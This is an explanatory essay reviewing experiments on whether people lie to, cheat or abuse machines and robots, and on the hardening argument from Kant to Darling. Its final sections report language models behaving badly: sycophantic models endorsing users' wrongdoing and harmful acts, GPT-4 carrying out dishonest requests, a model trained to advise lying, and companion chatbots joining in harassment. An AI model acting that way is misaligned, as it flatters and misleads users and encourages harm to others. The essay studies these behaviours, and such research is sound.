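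The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how much a whole group had. An honest group wins about half its tosses. If people report a share m of their losing tosses as wins, the total share of wins they report is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1. In the first wave of the experiment, people who used the form reported 62% wins, which means they misreported 24% of their losing tosses. People who called the experimenter misreported 7%.

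Over both waves, participants falsely reported about 9% of losing tosses as wins when dealing with a person and 22% when dealing with a machine. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, presents these figures as the shares of participants who cheated, but the share who lied at least once must be larger, unless every liar claimed ten wins.

People also told bolder lies to the machines. Luck alone would give 5.5% of people eight or more wins, but 8.4% of participants claimed that many to a human listener and 20.9% to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look plausible, were about equally common in both groups. This pattern would fit participants caring what the listener thought of them. Fear of punishment is a poorer explanation, because nobody could prove a lie and people who disliked risk did not cheat significantly less.

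An experimenter greeted every participant and knew their name, so even those who used the form had some contact with a person, but they could lie without anyone listening. Hearing a recorded voice made little difference. People who heard it misreported 20% of their losing tosses, compared with 23% for those who used the form in the same wave.

The form and the phone line were ordinary technology from 2013 and 2014, not AI. People also don't always lie much when no one is listening. The people who reported their own die rolls to Köbis and colleagues also used a computer, and nearly all were honest, perhaps because the computer had a record of the rolls. Cohn and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer.

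In the second experiment, 380 new participants reported ten coin tosses through the form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report the results through the form or in a call to the experimenter. They split almost evenly, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. So if an insurer adds a chatbot to its claims line and then finds more false claims there, its dishonest customers may simply have moved to the chatbot. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the first experiment.

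Biener and Waeber ran a similar test with a chatbot. Participants reported the result of a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either the chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot or person showed signs of agency, meaning the ability to act for oneself. People were least honest with a chatbot that showed no agency and most honest with a person who did. Signs of agency made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. However, people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a person, whereas participants in Zurich cheated about as much with the form as with the recorded voice. The two results are hard to reconcile if all that matters is whether a human is listening.

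### When the machine can check

Lying carried no risk in the Zurich experiments, but insurers and tax offices check at least some of what people tell them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) therefore added an audit. At Paderborn University in Germany, 170 students each drew a card numbered from one to six and privately reported the number. One winner per session received €15 times the reported number, subject to an audit by either the experimenter or a computer program.

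Higher numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and larger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. Suppose a winner drew a two. An honest report paid €30. If she reported a six, the auditor would check her card with a probability of 6/10 and then penalise her with a probability of 4/6, a 40% chance overall. She would get €90 if she escaped the penalty and €15 if she didn't, or €60 on average. Reporting the maximum was the best choice for anyone who didn't mind the risk.

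Some participants read these rules in advance. The others knew only that a person or a program would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the payment. Unknown to participants, almost all the cards were twos, so the researchers could identify the liars.

| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
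| Program | disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | undisclosed | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Program | undisclosed | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When participants knew the rules, it made no difference whether a person or a program did the audit. When they didn't, nearly half of those facing the program reported a six, compared with about a fifth of those facing a person. The share who lied at all did not differ reliably between the four groups, so the program seems to have affected mainly the size of the lies. Among people who lied without knowing the rules, the average overstatement was 3.7 points to the program and 3.1 to the person (p = 0.044). That comparison rests on 39 liars from four sessions, and a larger study could easily overturn it. Hiding the program's rules had a much clearer effect, raising the average overstatement from 2.4 points to 3.7 (p < 0.0001).

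Participants overwhelmingly saw the human as more prone to error and as having more discretion, and did not think the program was easier to fool. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that when the rules are unknown, people may see lying to a machine as a morally neutral gamble but still see lying to a person as lying. When the rules are known, the audit is a gamble with stated odds whether a person or a machine conducts it, which may be why the difference disappeared.

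### The average difference

People can also treat a machine worse than a person without lying to it. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) pooled experiments that compared a machine partner with a human one who performed equally well. This is the published version of the meta-analysis mentioned at the start. It covers 162 studies, 146 of which supplied its 468 effect sizes, but only a few studies concern morals. Nine measured prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game, and eight measured moral engagement, which includes moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt.

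The pooled effects are in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People behaved less prosocially with machines than with human partners (g = 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.82) and were less morally engaged (g = 0.38, 0.27 to 0.48). The first effect means that about 74% of people with a human partner would behave more prosocially than the average person with a machine. For moral engagement, the figure is about 65%.

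Zhou and colleagues did not test moderators (study features that might make an effect larger or smaller) for these two results, because the effects varied too little between studies to need explaining. They did find moderators for other responses. For instance, people held machines less responsible than humans in online studies of imagined encounters, but the difference was not significant in laboratory studies of real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people to imagine dealing with a machine, such as a robot cashier.

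Zhou and colleagues did not preregister the review, and their searches ended in February 2024. None of the included studies used generative AI, so the averages describe how people treated older and simpler machines. The two moral outcomes had too few studies for the review's test of publication bias, which required ten. Since the researchers did not look for unpublished work, the true differences could be smaller.

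In economic games where each player has to anticipate the other, the pooled difference was close to zero (0.09 lower with machines, with an interval from 0.18 lower to 0.01 higher), but some individual experiments have found that people exploit cooperative machines. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play games such as the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. Players expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but they cooperated less in return. They were taking advantage of a partner they expected to cooperate, rather than protecting themselves from one they distrusted. Karpus and other researchers later found this pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated the two kinds of partner much alike, so it does not seem to be a fixed human response to machines.

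### Can anyone wrong a machine?

A player who defects against a cooperative program in the prisoner's dilemma can defend what she did with an exemption argument:

1. Exploiting or deceiving someone is wrong because it harms or misleads somebody who has a stake in the matter.
2. A machine has no stake. It is no worse off with less money or with a false report in its memory.
3. In this encounter, nobody except the machine is on the losing side.
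4. The act therefore wrongs nobody, and she can do it without lowering her standards for how to treat others.

Some people would reject the first premise because they think lying is beneath them, whoever hears it. If they start lying to machines, they have lowered their own standards even though there is no victim. The second premise is a controversial claim about the nature of machines, but here it matters only whether the player believes it. Many people seem to believe it only in part. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments with a virtual ball-tossing game in which participants tried to compensate an artificial player that had been excluded, though they did less for it than for an excluded human.

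The argument depends mostly on its third premise, a factual claim that has to be checked case by case. It is true when someone keeps the whole sum in a dictator game with a computer, or defects against a program that plays on nobody's behalf. Some of the evidence behind the pooled drop in prosocial behaviour comes from such cases, so the 0.65 figure does not measure moral decline. The exemption also seems to cover insulting a chatbot or kicking a robot that nobody owns, unless doing so changes how a person later treats people.

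The third premise does not hold for the Zurich coin tosses. The machine lost nothing, because the researchers paid the francs whether a participant spoke to one of them or filled in a form. Someone who followed the exemption argument correctly would have been equally honest in both cases. Participants lied more on the form, so something else must explain the extra lies.

### When the machine stands in for someone

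A shop's chatbot also loses nothing when a customer keeps the shop's money. In *No one is watching* (2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo asked British adults to imagine buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% voucher and getting 30% off by mistake. Either an employee named Alex or an AI chatbot made the mistake, which cost the retailer £200 in both versions. Among 128 participants, the average intention to keep the money was 5.4 out of 7 when the chatbot made the mistake and 4.7 when Alex did.

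In a pilot study, 94 people predicted how much an airline passenger would claim for luggage worth £500 when the airline would pay up to £1,500 without asking for proof. They expected him to exaggerate more if an AI handled the request than if an employee did, with average predicted claims of £807 and £726.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants only imagined the money and both differences barely pass the usual test of significance (p = 0.048 and 0.042). Another study, with 241 people, also found a stronger intention to keep the £200 with the chatbot, but the reported spread of answers is impossibly wide for the seven-point scale described. In the last study, with 196 people, the difference in intentions was not significant. When those participants had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, dealing with the chatbot rather than Alex made no detectable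 difference.

If the difference is real, a defender of the exemption could reply that Alex might have to answer for the missing £200, in which case cheating the shop would hurt one more person when a human had made the mistake than when a machine had. Alex also apologised to the customer, which may have earned some goodwill. But neither point applies well to the luggage story, where the employee had made no mistake and only handled the claim.

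Espartel and colleagues offer a different explanation, that customers feel less judged by a machine. In their last study, some participants were first asked to write about a time when someone had judged them. The others rated their worry about being judged at 3.2 out of 7 with Alex and 1.7 with the chatbot. The writing task did not raise the chatbot figure. This fits the bold lies in Zurich. Dealing with a machine seems to remove much of the discomfort of being seen as a wrongdoer, even though the shop loses just as much.

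People may also feel less discomfort at seeing themselves as wrongdoers. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that people expected to feel less guilty about misconduct towards AI agents and robots than towards human staff. Giving the machines humanlike features reduced the misconduct, whereas the recorded voice in Zurich did not. Feeling less guilt makes sense if only the machine loses. If a shop bears the loss, the customer may be applying the exemption where its third premise is false. In that case she has lost sight of the real victim, which is one of Bandura's forms of moral disengagement.

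Direct tests of that idea have given mixed results. Scores on a short moral disengagement questionnaire did not significantly explain the difference between Alex and the chatbot, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that explanation. Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, found more misconduct towards AI agents in a servant role than towards those in a partner role, and attributed this to moral disengagement. Because they compared two kinds of AI, their result does not settle why people treat AI and humans differently.

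Customers' dishonesty may also depend on the particular machine. The University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (2026) describes studies in which people imagined that a supermarket cashier, either human or robot, had undercharged them. They were told that the cashier was quick or slow to learn from errors that customers reported. Slow learning made people more dishonest toward the robot but not toward the human. Either kind of slow learner might repeat the error after a customer reported it, and the store loses the same amount in both cases, so neither fact seems to explain the difference. Perhaps customers blame the store for using a machine that can't improve, and see the undercharge as the store's own fault.

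None of these explanations requires people to think cheating a shop has become more acceptable. A customer may think keeping £200 is just as wrong when a chatbot made the mistake as when Alex did, but keep it only from the chatbot because nobody is there to think badly of her. To find out whether people's moral judgement changes along with their behaviour, researchers would have to ask them how wrong the act is in each case, as well as what they would do.

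The exemption is weakest for a tax office, because other taxpayers bear the loss. Tax offices also tend not to tell people exactly how they choose which returns to check, and the students in Paderborn told their biggest lies to a program when its rules weren't disclosed. Protte and Mir Djawadi point out that even published rules can be opaque to a taxpayer who doesn't understand tax law. Explaining the program's rules might discourage the most extreme false claims but encourage moderate ones. When the rules were disclosed, 10% of the students reported a six to the program, compared with 47% when they weren't, while 39% told smaller lies, compared with 11%.

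## Cruelty to robots and the argument that it hardens people

In 2014 the researchers David Smith and Frauke Zeller sent out a hitchhiking robot called hitchBOT. Strangers drove it across Canada and around Germany. Two weeks into its trip through the United States, somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms.

A customer who lies to a shop's chatbot can make money from it, but this vandal gained nothing except perhaps some fun. The act also looks like something people do to each other and to animals. An old argument about such acts is that cruelty to a lifelike thing might be bad even if the thing can't suffer, because it makes the cruel person harsher toward those who can. Whether that is true depends partly on what people are doing and feeling when they mistreat a robot.

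### Shocks and hammers

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers give an actor what they believed were real electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a word test. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a robot in the actor's place. Twenty students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven tested it on word pairs and raised the voltage by 15 volts after every shock. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and said in a synthetic voice that its circuits couldn't handle the voltage and that the shocks were hurting. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. All twenty continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

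Bartneck and colleagues compare this with 40% in Milgram's work, although most people remember 65%. The 65% comes from his best-known version, in which 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts while the victim sat in another room and could be heard only when he pounded on the wall. The 40% comes from a variant called "Proximity", in which the victim was in the same room and 16 of 40 people continued to the end. Proximity is the closer match, since the robot sat on the table in front of the participants. Using 65% instead would make little difference to the conclusion, because if each participant had a 65% chance of continuing to the end, all twenty would do so in only about one in 5,500 such experiments.

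A bigger weakness of the comparison is that Bartneck and colleagues had no human victim in their experiment, and instead compared Dutch participants in 2005 with Americans Milgram tested some forty years earlier. Their participants also had good reason to think nobody was being hurt. Many people would obey an experimenter who told them to damage his own equipment, and doing so wouldn't make them cruel.

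In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) had people hit a robot with a hammer instead of shocking it. Twenty-five design students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The researchers had adjusted the light sensors so that some robots followed the beam well and others badly. The experimenter then told the students that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and that they had to kill it at once so that it could not pass on its genes to the next generation. Students hit the "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones.

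Those blows are hard to interpret. The difference barely passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.045), and the number of hits did not predict how many pieces the robot ended up in. Bartneck and Hu point out that a student who pitied the robot might have killed it with one hard stroke. A camera fault also kept them from measuring how long people hesitated, which was what they most wanted to know. One student protested, "This is inhumane!", and almost everyone on the few usable recordings giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had. The researchers took the laughter as a sign of strain.

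### Watching a robot suffer

Videos allow researchers to study reactions to abuse without destroying more robots. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people one video of somebody being friendly to Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and another of somebody torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, forty volunteers took part, and the robot purred and babbled when petted but cried and choked when abused. The torture video made viewers more physically agitated, and they felt worse after it and expressed concern for the robot. Playing with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference.

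People react less strongly to the abuse of a robot than to the abuse of a human. For *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (2022), Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues made four versions of an 11-second video in which a man shoves a victim against a table and suffocates the victim with a plastic bag and then a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot that looked male or female. The 417 viewers felt somewhat less distress for the robots than for the humans (d = 0.23) and clearly less sympathy (d = 0.48). Men, but not the other participants, were more amused by the abuse of a robot than by that of a person.

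A robot's body may also affect how people react to its mistreatment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three robots being mistreated. People reported more anger over a two-legged robot and a humanoid one (averages of 4.2 and 4.1) than over a spider-like one (3.0). But the clips showed different acts. A person broke off the spider's legs one by one, while the two-legged robot was kicked and the humanoid was hit and taunted, so the study can't separate the effect of the body from the effect of the abuse. Some viewers of the spider said it was no big deal because it couldn't feel pain. Others felt sorry for it and called their own pity irrational. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) describes the same kinds of video and a sample that matches in size, age and sex, so it is probably not an independent confirmation.

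People's moral judgements differ less between robot and human victims than their feelings do. In 2019 the video studio Corridor Digital released a spoof in which people kick, taunt and finally shoot a humanoid robot. The robot was an animation laid over an actor's movements, so the studio also had footage of the same abuse with a human victim. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed 14 clips from one version or the other and analysed the ratings of 127 people. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required", abuse of the robot averaged 2.53 and abuse of the man averaged 2.40. The difference is not statistically significant, and a true gap of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely.

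However, each participant saw only one kind of victim. Someone who watches 14 clips of a robot being hurt may compare them with other ways of treating robots, without considering whether hurting a man the same way would be worse. The ratings did differ for two final clips, in which the victim fought back and viewers found the robot's violence less acceptable than the man's (2.99 against 3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think a robot deserves protection from harm but has no right to defend itself, much as many people think of animals.

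In an experiment at Yale, a person working for the researchers mistreated a small toy robot called Cozmo in front of participants, while other Cozmos either displayed sadness or did not react. People stepped in more often when the other robots displayed sadness, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, they did not rate the treatment as more abusive or say they felt more empathy for the victim. The researchers told Yale Daily News that they did not know what moved people to help. If people can behave more kindly without reporting more sympathy, a questionnaire about feelings could also miss a change for the worse in their behavior.

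### Abuse that nobody ordered

Unlike the people in these studies, some children in a Japanese shopping mall set out to hurt a robot. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić and colleagues (2015) observed children who blocked the path of a humanoid robot called Robovie, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict when abuse was likely and programmed the robot to move towards adults before it started, which reduced the abuse.

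Most people don't abuse robots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites the mall study for a physical abuse rate of about 8%, while estimates of verbal abuse in other settings range from 10% to almost half. The range is so wide partly because researchers count different things as abuse.

Estimates of how often people mistreat chatbots depend heavily on how researchers count mistreatment. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare chatbots. Their two automatic detectors flagged about 5% of users' messages, but many of these were requests for offensive material or harmless messages that contained a suspicious phrase. After correcting a narrower set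 of flags for such errors, the researchers estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.9% of messages. Even this figure includes attempts to bully the chatbot into breaking its rules, which may not be hostile. The detectors also missed some abuse, and people who visit a site to test chatbots are not typical users.

### From Kant's dog to Darling's robots

Immanuel Kant condemned cruelty to animals, although he thought people had no direct duties to them because animals are not rational. In his lectures on ethics he discussed a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer earn its keep. Kant held that the man damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to other people to preserve, but does not wrong the dog. His reason was that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards humans as well. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant added that such cruelty dulls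 a person's sympathy with suffering, and that this sympathy greatly helps people treat others well.

Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2016). She noted that parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly to save the toy, but also because the child might then kick a cat or another child. She suggested that if robots become lifelike enough, society might have reason to protect them by law, as it protects animals, because mistreating them could affect how people behave. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019) extend the worry to military robots, which might change attitudes to killing, and sex robots, which might change attitudes to women.

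The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Abusing a lifelike robot exercises the same dispositions as abusing a living being.
2. Dispositions grow stronger when people exercise them.
3. Stronger dispositions show in how a person treats people and animals.
4. So people who abuse lifelike robots become crueller to people and animals.

The argument that cruelty to robots hardens people can be sound even if robots feel nothing, so it is not refuted by the exemption argument, that no one is wronged when only a machine loses. It also makes a testable prediction, unlike the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim, which Bartneck and Keijsers cite, that kicking a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the kicker. Sparrow's claim could be true even if kicking the robot did not change the kicker at all.

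### Is it the same disposition?

The first step of the argument is harder to defend for Darling's robot than for Kant's dog. A man who beats a dog has to ignore real pain, and he generally knows it, whereas someone who hits a robot usually believes it feels none. The two acts would exercise the same disposition only if the look and sound of suffering were enough to engage it.

For some people they seem to be. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, a paper on how people see minds in robots they harm, cites an experiment in which people hesitated longer to strike a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its likes and experiences. In that experiment, which Darling ran with two colleagues, people who scored high on concern for others also hesitated longer. This suggests that the robot engaged some of the same sympathy that protects people.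 Researchers at Radboud University similarly found that people felt guiltier about treating a robot badly when it seemed to be in pain, according to heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*

The children who abused the robot Robovie in a mall are a more troubling case. Nomura and colleagues interviewed some of them, aged five to nine, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing to it. Many were curious about how it would react or enjoyed the abuse. A child who kicks a robot to see how it reacts, believing it can perceive the kick, is doing something quite close to tormenting an animal.

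Insulting a voice assistant is often like swearing at a car that won't start. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, argue that such insults may be playful or a way of relieving tension, and that nobody can tell which without knowing the context. They describe an earlier study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky, whose users were far more abusive than people are with each other but seemed to know that their words did no harm. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to send a hostile message just after a chatbot had apologised, though such messages were still rare. Since chatbots mostly apologise when something has gone wrong, much of this hostility may just be annoyance at a tool that doesn't work.

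The hardening argument applies best to people who feel that the robot is suffering and hurt it anyway, but those feelings also keep many people from hurting it. The people who abuse robots most freely may be those who see only a machine, and so have little sympathy to lose. The adults most at risk would then be people who feel sorry for a robot but have to mistreat it repeatedly, for instance as part of their job. The participants in Eindhoven were in that position, though only for a single session.

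### Practice or release

Attacking a robot might also make people gentler, by letting them work off their anger on something that can't be hurt. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* raises this possibility, and Garcia Goo and colleagues cite design research by Luria and others on destroying robots as an emotional release. If that is right, the second step of the argument is wrong for angry people, and a robot that screams convincingly might be useful.

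The best evidence on whether cruelty to robots hardens people comes from an experiment with a punching bag. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002), students received insulting comments on an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. Afterwards, they could all blast the insulter with loud noise. Those who had hit the bag while thinking about the insulter were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

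This counts against the idea of release and shows that hitting an object can be followed by worse treatment of a human being. But it doesn't establish hardening. The victim was the person who had provoked the students, the test came within minutes, and what the students were thinking about mattered as well as the punching. Someone who hits a robot while brooding over his boss may well be nastier to the boss that afternoon, but that doesn't show he will be nastier to strangers next month.

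Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats became more common as a chatbot session went on, whereas attempts to make the chatbot break its rules came mostly in the first message. This too fits poorly with the release theory, which predicts that people will calm down after a few insults. But people may get more frustrated as a chatbot keeps failing, and a session with a good chatbot may end before the user loses patience.

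Whether abuse becomes a habit probably also depends on the response it gets. A person who insults a friend may lose the friend, but chatbots sold as companions often reward abuse. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of conversations with such chatbots, found that users started most of the harmful exchanges and that the chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent language. It warns that this could normalise abuse in the wider world. That fear is reasonable, but the study looked only at conversations with chatbots, not at how users treated anyone else.

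### Cruel people may simply abuse robots too

The hardening argument predicts that people who kick robots also treat people badly. But the same pattern would appear if robots changed nobody and unkind people were unkind to everything.

Strait and colleagues compared 20 Twitter users who had been abusive to a humanlike robot with 20 who had written to one without being abusive. The robots, Bina48 and Sophia, had accounts on the site. The researchers read 50 of each user's other tweets, 25 from before the message to the robot and 25 from after it. Users who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of these tweets, compared with 3% for the others. This is a large difference (d = 1.07), though the groups were small.

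Strait and colleagues think people abuse robots because of either an antisocial personality or a spell of bad temper. They combined the tweets from before and after, so their result can't show whether anyone got worse. Comparing the two sets would have been a simple first test of hardening, though one rude message to a robot is a very small amount of abuse.

Other findings also suggest that the abusers differ from the start. In the study by Garcia Goo and colleagues, viewers who were more hostile to women, or more in favour of social hierarchies, were more amused by the abuse. Zeng and colleagues found that some chatbots received 13 times as much harassment as others, and that the difference was largest in users' opening messages, before the chatbots had replied. Most of the variation seems to come from which users a chatbot attracts and what those users want to try.

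Research on animal cruelty has run into the same problem, although its victims really suffer. Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals in Massachusetts with those of 153 of their neighbours. The animal abusers were much more likely to have committed violent crimes, but they had also committed more property and drug offences, and the animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. This fits a general tendency to break rules better than a progression from hurting animals to hurting people. The study does not rule out that abusing animals hardens some people, but even for animals, Kant's own example, the link between the two kinds of cruelty is weak evidence that one causes the other.

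### The comparison with violent games

Video games offer a better test of whether mistreating lifelike figures changes how people treat each other, because researchers have followed thousands of players over time. Players shoot and stab characters that bleed and scream, often for hours a week, and know that nobody is hurt. BBC Science Focus gives the usual objection to the hardening argument, which is that a person can play Grand Theft Auto without trying to run people over in the car park at work.

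Two research teams have pooled the long-term studies of violent video games and drawn opposite conclusions. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent games more were later slightly more physically aggressive, even after accounting for how aggressive they were at the start. The standardised effect, roughly comparable to a correlation, was about 0.11, and fell to about 0.08 after adjustment for all the other differences the studies had measured.

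Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059. In the studies that best followed good research practice, it was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also smaller over longer periods, although it should grow if each hour of play adds a little aggression.

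| Estimate | Size of the link | Heavier players who would later be more aggressive than the median |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 50% |
| Drummond and colleagues, best studies | 0.012 | about 50.4% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all studies | 0.059 | about 51.9% |
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusted | 0.08 | about 52.5% |

The last column treats each figure as a plain correlation and defines heavier players as those who play more than the median. Both sides find a small positive link overall, so their results are much closer than their conclusions. They disagree about whether the link reflects an effect of the games or flaws in the studies. Lima and Morisseau, who also draw the parallel, describe the harm from games as "largely reassessed". That is fair about the size of the harm, but it omits that some researchers still find an effect.

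If robots worked like games, then, abusing them would make little difference to how most people treat others. Robots have bodies, however, and BBC Science Focus notes that people respond differently to a physical robot than to a character on a screen, partly because they react instinctively to movement and will treat even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive. Kicking a robot also uses the same movements as kicking a dog, whereas a player only presses buttons. Games give people far more practice, though. A teenager may kill thousands of characters in a year, while few people will ever hit a robot more than a handful of times. The games evidence therefore makes a large hardening effect less likely without ruling one out.

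### What people do afterwards

An experiment could test directly whether cruelty to robots hardens people by having randomly chosen people abuse a robot and then observing how they treat a person or an animal. No published experiment appears to have done this with physical abuse. Lima and Morisseau found little evidence that people carry abuse of AI assistants over into real life, and called for long-term studies.

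The closest test involves harsh words to a chatbot. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to use ChatGPT to draft a company's public statement and to get advice on an ethical dilemma. The supervisors were randomly assigned to blame ChatGPT for its answers and say it should be ashamed, to be angry with it, to praise it, or to stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting an important safety check on a new product. Raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored 151 of these emails for hostility on a five-point scale. People who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08, and people who had praised it averaged 1.21.

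That difference is substantial, but the blaming may not have caused it. Bernays and colleagues report a difference between the blame and praise groups, but none between either group and the neutral group, so praising ChatGPT may have made people kinder. They also do not report harsher emails from the people who had been angry with ChatGPT, though we would expect these if hostility itself carried over. The blamers had also just practised reprimanding ChatGPT for poor work, and the fictional Jamie's mistake gave them an opportunity to do the same again. They may have reused the tone without caring any less about Jamie.

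Studies of everyday use have found even less sign of hardening. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their general politeness with their politeness to digital assistants. According to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), they found little reason to think that assistants were making adults ruder to other people. This result is reassuring but not strong, because the study measured people only once, which can't show whether they changed, and it did not cover children.

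Robot abuse might also affect people who witness it. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) describes research led by Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University, in which customers who saw someone mistreat a service robot either came to regard this as normal or felt empathy for the robot. In Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Gong speculates that regarding the mistreatment as normal "may spillover" into how customers treat human staff.

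The gap has partly practical causes. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that lifelike robots are expensive to destroy, that ethics boards are wary of such experiments, and that people behave better when they know a researcher is watching. But a first test could use cheap crawling robots like those in Bartneck and Hu's study. One group would smash a robot with a hammer, another would take one apart with a screwdriver, and a third would never touch one. Everyone would then divide $10 with a real stranger. If the hammer group gave less than both other groups, that would be the first direct evidence for Kant's argument as applied to machines. To show that the hammer group had become harder people, the researchers would have to invite everyone back a month later and find the same difference.

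## Advice, example and approval from a machine

A machine can also affect a person's morals through what it tells him. Suppose a waiter mentions to a chatbot that he has been pocketing cash tips he is supposed to share with his colleagues. The chatbot could argue for a view, for instance that pooling tips is unfair to the best waiters. It could recommend an act, such as keeping tonight's cash too. It could set an example by leaving cash sales out of the accounts when he asks it to do the books for his catering business. Or it could approve of what he has already done by telling him he earned the money.

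An amoral agent doesn't do all of these by default. It has no moral convictions, so it will argue consistently for one view only if someone instructs it to, as the researchers who tested moral argument did. It usually needs some prompting to advise lying as well, though perhaps not always. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) mentions software that analyses recorded sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. If deceiving customers increases sales, such software could find that pattern and recommend deception without anyone intending it to. An agent sets a bad example whenever it carries out a dishonest request, as GPT-4 usually did in the die-roll experiments.

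Language models need no special prompting to approve of what users do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 language models with those of people. The models approved of what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did, a tendency known as sycophancy. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Other prompts described harmful or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Of the replies that took a position on these acts, 47% endorsed them. Cheng and colleagues think this happens partly because developers train models to satisfy users in the moment.

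The 49% is a rough figure because it depends on which people the models are compared with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of people in a letter to *Science*, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now.

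### Advice to lie

Leib and colleagues first had 367 people write advice for someone about to do the die-roll task in private. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader then reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. The researchers trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on the two sets of texts so that it could write honest or dishonest advice. They screened all the texts for clarity and, for each kind of advice, kept 20 from the writers and 20 from the model.

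Another 1,817 people then rolled a die, most of them after reading one of these texts. Each pip they reported was worth 50 pence, although only one participant in ten was paid. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who had read no advice averaged 3.98, so some lied without being advised to. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when it came from the model and 4.58 when it came from a person. The average overstatement more than doubled, from about half a pip to about 1.1. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether the model or a person wrote it.

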